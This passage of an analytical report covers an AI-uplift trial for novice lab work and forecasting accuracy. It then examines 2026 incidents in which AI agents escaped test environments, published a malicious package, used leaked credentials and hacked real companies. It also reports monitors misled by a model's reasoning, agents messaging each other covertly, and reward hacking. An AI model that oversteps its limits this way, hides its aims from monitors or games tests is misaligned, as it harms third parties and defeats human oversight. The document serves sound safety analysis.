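The cell-growing result also fits poorly with the common belief that tacit knowledge has to be learned from a mentor. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People traditionally learn these skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices succeeded with no mentor and no AI. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can pick up basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in making the right choices before the bench work starts.

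Many of them failed at it because of bad advice. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 members of the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if the rate is calculated from all 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate for everybody else.

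The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's co-authors, who wants such trials run about every six months. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle than staffing, since four people had worked on the trial for more than a year. AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

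A repeat of the trial could give a noticeably different result. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for the DNA task. If better advice had led all 60 to the right choices, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That assumption is generous, and the estimate covers only one of the three core tasks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a higher score in a repeat would not show that a novice could do the whole job alone.

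### What each group had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
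|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the virologists knew the work best. The virologists overestimated the amateurs' success rate by about 35 percentage points for the group with AI and by 23 points for the group without it, so most of their error had nothing to do with AI. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways there are to get it wrong.

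Judging by the medians, the virologists and the superforecasters expected AI to have similar effects, adding ten and eight percentage points respectively. The biosecurity experts probably expected the largest effect, because combining their forecasts with the virologists' lowers the median for unaided novices from 30 to 20 per cent but leaves the median for novices with AI at 40. These experts, who think about AI-assisted attacks for a living, may have been more impressed by the test scores, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to enter the field.

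How badly the forecasters did depends on what they were estimating. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, as forecast, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about one in a million, so that forecast was wrong. But the same medians imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out because its interval goes up to 2.62. The virologists did worst on the success rate, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives for the core tasks, though with a wide range around it. Righetti's formula uses the success rate itself, and the virologists' 40 per cent would have inflated its result nearly eightfold.

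The differences between the groups are uncertain too. None that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they resampled the answers to see how much the ranking depended on who happened to take part, the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that the order was due to luck. Every forecaster was also predicting the same trial, so a group that tends to give low estimates would look accurate if the result happened to be low.

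### High scores and little help

Forecasters in 2025 underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors may come from judging AI as if it were a human test-taker. People who can answer the test's questions have nearly always spent years at a bench, so a high score is good evidence of their practical skill. A specialist who assumes the same of AI will think the test is very hard for a model to pass and will expect a great deal from any model that does. But a model can learn the answers from text, and a novice using it still has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and keep the cells alive.

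Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many people in the AI group made little use of what the models could do. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

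Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Some of the overestimate in the forecasts for this trial may reflect that general tendency and have little to do with AI.

The two errors don't cancel out in a threat model. One leads an analyst to overstate what a novice can do with today's model, and the other can leave a company with no safeguards ready when models gain the next ability. According to the METR account, filters for dangerous requests probably took months to develop.

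### How views of epidemic risk moved

The forecasters also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, and half of the answers lay between 0.005 and 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

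That is a modest change after such a surprise, but it isn't unreasonable. The trial concerned one barrier for one kind of attacker, and the question covered states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents as well. The forecasters' answers about a future repeat show how much weight they gave to that barrier. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and still only 5 per cent without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Suppose that a share *s* of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. Then

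(1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 0.7 / 0.3, which gives *s* ≈ 0.33

The forecasters' answers fit a view in which novices with AI account for about a third of the danger. Nobody asked them for this figure, and it comes from their median answers, but it gives a better idea of what they believed than the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent does.

The respondents who predicted the trial most accurately differed only slightly from the others in their views of the danger. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. Half of them initially gave estimates between 0.01 and 0.725 per cent, so they disagreed with each other almost as widely as the other respondents did.

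In the second survey, forecasts for future repeats of the trial were much closer together, after people had seen the result and each other's forecasts. They may have agreed more because they had better information or because they moved towards the middle of the group, and the survey can't separate the two. The panel expected success with AI to reach only 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent by 2030. It made these forecasts just after being surprised by a low result, and before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure was due to bad advice, so they could turn out to be too low this time.

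### The 2022 tournament

An earlier and larger exercise suggests why superforecasters did well on the trial. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Four of the questions concerned how well AI would do on tests by a certain date. The table shows how likely each group had thought the result that actually occurred:

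| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have given the combination a probability of 1 in 32,000. But the same general progress in AI lay behind all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate ones.

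Over all the settled questions in the tournament, though, the superforecasters and the domain experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

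A preference for low numbers and little change would explain most of this. It helped superforecasters on carbon capture and the Active Site trial, where little happened, but hurt them on AI test scores, which changed a lot. Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. A company that wants to know when the next model will reach some score should therefore probably extend the current trend first, then ask its panel for reasons to depart from it.

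### Near-term accuracy and rare catastrophes

The institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions, such as those about AI test scores and carbon capture, with their beliefs about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. Optimists and pessimists about humanity's future had been equally good at predicting the previous three years, so their track records don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust.

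Williams reports that biorisk experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about biological risk after the tournament. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1 per cent, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012 per cent. Only seven biorisk experts answered that question, and the organisers had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts may be unusually concerned for their field. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack. Williams suggests that one or both groups hadn't reconciled their overall estimate with their answers about particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route nobody asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

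One long-standing difficulty is choosing a reference class. For attacks with biological weapons, some forecasters wanted to count attempts and suspected uses as well as confirmed uses. Most counted only events that would have met the question's exact definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for nearly all of the questions. Forecasting short-run questions gives little practice in making this choice, because those questions usually come with a recent trend.

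Time doesn't settle such disputes at any useful speed either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent, and that both seem equally credible today. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.13 to 1, and it would take about 190 such years to reach ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but by then it would be too late to use that estimate.

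In 2005, long before anyone worried about chatbots, the office of the American senator Richard Lugar polled more than 80 experts on national security and weapons proliferation. It used their answers to put the risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world at as much as 70 per cent over ten years. No nuclear attack followed, and no biological attack killed large numbers of people, but in 2013 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds in Syria. This record can be cited as evidence that the experts were alarmist or that they were right, and a single forecast covering four kinds of weapon can't show which kinds they understood.

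Forecasts about the separate steps of a scenario are easier to check. An eight-week laboratory trial showed that most people had predicted the novices' success rate wrongly, and an analyst could now replace the virologists' estimate of 30 per cent with a measured figure, at least for the tasks in the trial. The analyst can't get a measured figure for how many people would try to start an epidemic, and a good record at predicting laboratory results is little evidence that someone can estimate that number well.

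## Whether an AI agent should be modelled as a fault, a tool or an adversary

A threat model for a deliberate epidemic includes a person who wants to cause one, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems without anyone wanting them to. Analysts can treat an agent as a component that fails, a tool that someone uses, or an actor that takes its own course of action. Their choice determines which older field they borrow from.

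### One event described in three ways

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined break-ins by its own Claude models. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5 during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

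A reliability engineer would see two failed barriers: the isolation of the test and the model's tendency to stay within its task. The engineer would ask how often each fails and whether a single cause could disable both. Engineers have long experience with such questions, but they usually assume that a component doesn't search for a way round the barrier.

An analyst of misuse would start with the user. Here the users were testers who wanted to measure the model's hacking skill and meant no harm, so the analyst would have no attacker to study. Righetti's formula for bioterrorism has the same limitation, because if nobody tries to cause an epidemic, R is zero, which makes the product zero.

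A security analyst would ask what the agent could access, who would notice if it went too far and who could stop it. These questions don't depend on what the agent wants. However, many practices analysts use against insiders were designed for employees, who know they could lose their jobs or go to prison.

| The agent as | What went wrong | Main remedies | Assumption that may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
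| A component | The isolation failed, then the model's restraint failed | Inspection, backups, stronger isolation | Failures don't depend on the barriers |
| A tool | Testers gave a hacking tool an open connection | Limits on who may use it, filters on dangerous requests | The agent does only what its user wants |
| An actor | An agent with too much access went beyond its task | Narrow access rights, monitoring, a way to stop it | The agent responds to rules as an employee would |

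A remedy can work even when the threat model behind it is wrong. Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, even though no customer intended the harm. The testers had left the filters off, as they usually do when measuring what a model can do.

### What a hazard review would have caught

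On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found, including the PyPI case, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

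All four incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular, and in all four the models had internet access by mistake. An ordinary hazard review, which asks what would happen if each barrier failed, should have caught this. If the isolation failed, a model with instructions to attack and no filters could reach the public internet. A reviewer could have seen this danger without any theory of AI and asked someone to test the connection before each exercise.

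The checks that Anthropic says it missed are equally conventional. They include validating every route to the internet, watching the logs in real time and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. The misconfiguration resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Nobody had told the models which systems were within the limits of the exercise, a kind of gap that Khlaaf's description of operating conditions is meant to close. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

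The exercises may have escaped a review because they looked harmless. Everything in them was fictional, so there was nothing valuable to damage. Anthropic now says developers have to change how they model such threats, because a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that holds no sensitive information.

Closing the connection would not have prevented every incident of this kind. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The OpenAI models had no open connection and got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which a reviewer checking the isolation against a list of known flaws would have missed.

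Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google also confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker. McKerchar argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome, and draws the same lessons from the Anthropic incidents. This is a fair account of how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they went on to attack what they found.

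### What a hazard review would have missed

Anthropic's July report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been doing what the exercise asked while falsely believing that their surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

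It changed its view after testing how Mythos 5 handled evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the output it had received at each step, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such evidence only three times, about 1 per cent of the time. The model could evidently recognize a real system, but during the task it explained the signs away. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

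The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, this time with stronger evidence that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the network might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. A correct belief was therefore not enough to prevent the harm, which the July report had blamed on a false belief.

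Anthropic calls these two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A hazard reviewer might have listed "model ignores warning" as a possible failure, but would have had trouble giving it a probability. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. An analyst who used the first result in an event tree would give the warning a 10 per cent chance of failing, when the right figure three turns later was 60 per cent.

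The overall failure rate depends even more on the circumstances. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation, where a misconfigured exercise could not be solved within its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in about a third. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the search covered several models and the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. But they show why a failure rate per run is of little use to an assessor who doesn't know how often an agent will face an impossible task and have a way past its limits. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often that will happen either.

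A safety engineer would recognise one of the contributing decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. Even a reviewer who didn't know how biased reasoning arises could have asked for better evidence before anyone removed a safeguard.

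### Resting safety on the systems around the model

If engineers can't establish how an agent will behave, they can try to make its behaviour matter less. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper for a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, suggests this for nuclear plants. Its example is a machine-learning program that controls the level of liquid in a tank. If the program has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for that one use. If it still fails, a separate safety system prevents serious consequences. The claim that the plant is safe can then rest on the traditional systems rather than on the AI.

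The arithmetic shows how much work the other systems have to do. Bye contrasts AI that gives correct answers 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. Suppose that an AI model fails in 6 per cent of the cases where it matters, and that a backup catches its failures independently. To reach one in a million, the backup may fail no more than once in 60,000 times:

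0.06 × 1/60,000 = 0.000001

Making the AI ten times more reliable would relax the requirement to one in 6,000. Either way, most of the safety comes from the backup. Bye holds that a change in technology should not change the required level of safety.

The calculation works only if the AI model can't affect the backup. A program that can only open and close a valve can't, but OpenAI's agents had a way to do so because they could look for flaws in the isolation itself. Bye doesn't settle when a system counts as confined or whether it has hidden links to other systems. An agent also tends to be useful because it has wide access, so confining it enough to make it as safe as possible would often remove the reason for using it.

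OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the main defences change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations of suspicious accounts.

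OpenAI in effect treats a new model as an untrusted actor while it is in the laboratory, as something like a new employee when it is used inside the company, and more as a tool that customers might misuse after release. The move from the laboratory to internal use is the hardest to justify, because the model gains access to valuable systems just as it stops being isolated. OpenAI's main evidence for allowing this move is how the model behaved in tests.

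The stop mechanism comes more directly from engineering. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. Engineers call this fail-safe design because a fault leads to the safer state.

The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide whether to stop a job, as an incident on 20 September shows. An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now also pauses the work automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so people no longer have to make that decision in the most urgent cases. After the incident,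 the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. Engineers in older industries would then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. The MIRI engineer wrote in 2025 that no major AI company appeared to have published a concrete estimate of it. Data for such an estimate may now be accumulating. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments.

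OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. This partly addresses the York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases begin only when the model is finished. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

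### An insider without a record

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed insider risk as a different precedent in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

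The comparison is useful because a company can limit what an agent can do without first determining its aims, just as a bank restricts what its cashiers can reach without accusing any of them of theft. Calling the agents in Anthropic's cases adversaries would go beyond the evidence, since the investigation found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But an agent without hostile aims can still behave in some ways like an adaptive adversary. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried a similar action next, so an analyst should not assume that blocking one action will prevent further attempts.

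The comparison is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Investigators understand the usual motives of human insiders, such as money or a grudge. Employers can check a person's record, and most employees fear punishment. A new model has no employment history, and its predecessor's good conduct may not carry over. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, but this changes the model and doesn't deter it the way a prison sentence deters a person.

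Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 100 is unreliable. A company with 100 employees would expect to have about one unreliable employee, and the other 99 may notice. If the company instead runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, either all the copies have the flaw or none do. The average number of unreliable workers is the same, but if the model is flawed, no reliable copy is left to raise the alarm.

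Even a different model may not be an independent check. In a test by Anthropic, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Fraud investigators know not to rely on a suspect's explanation, and the same rule seems to apply to monitoring AI agents. But a model's reasoning can also provide the best evidence. The monitor would probably have missed the harm done by the internal research model if that model had not described it.

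Investigators of AI have an advantage over investigators of people because they can return an agent to the moment of a decision, change one fact and rerun the decision many times. The July report described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model stopped the attack by itself. When Anthropic reran that case, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

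### Agents in groups

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, but companies also run agents in large groups. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on one hard problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞. In the Hugging Face case, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for each other on a shared internal service. An analyst who assessed each agent alone would have missed what they could do together. Anthropic is adapting its tests to include several agents at once.

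Knowledge about human organizations suggests another danger to look for. People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team might do the same. Suppose a single agent checks for a certain danger 80 per cent of the time. If three agents each did so independently, all three would fail to check only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if each checks only 30 per cent of the time because the others are there, all three fail to check 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), which is worse than the 20 per cent for one agent alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst shouldn't estimate a team's failure rate by testing agents singly and multiplying their failure rates.

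Human organizations often make one person responsible for a hazard, as financial firms do when they give each type of risk a single owner. A company could make one agent in a team responsible for a hazard and measure whether the team then checks more often. Agents may not share people's reasons for holding back from checking, so the company would need to test whether agents hold back at all, and whether giving one of them responsibility helps, before relying on this approach.

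### When a test predicts behaviour in use

Each of the three approaches relies on tests at some point. An engineer tests a component, a misuse analyst measures what a tool can do, and a company that takes on an AI "insider" uses tests in place of a background check. Unlike a component such as a pump, an AI model may have information about who is testing it and what result they want.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If a flawed training task rewards something its designers didn't want, the model may learn to look for such shortcuts, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes for a related problem, mild forms of biased reasoning. In 42 per cent of those episodes, the model argued, in effect, that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing.

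Such habits can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The setup was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often models in use behave this way. But a model that has learned to do what earns a good score may also behave well in a safety test only to score well.

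A passed test is then weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that a sound model passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If the flaw works like a crack in a pipe, a flawed model might pass only 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent.

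If the flaw is a tendency to please the grader, the flawed model might pass 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation then gives about 19 per cent, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test, and repeating it would hardly help. A failure would still be worth investigating, whichever kind of flaw caused it.

A test can also mislead when a model recognizes it as a test. In Anthropic's simulation of the misconfigured exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated in their reasoning that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the simulation can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, which is what Anthropic most needed to know. Letting them attack real companies to find out would be unsafe. Many training environments are also simulations, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are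 in one whenever they are unsure.

Tests that resemble actual use seem to help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. It also began to monitor what whole sequences of actions were leading to, since each action may be permissible on its own.

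Tests built from incidents cover only failures that someone has already seen. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It added such a test after its models had broken into real companies.
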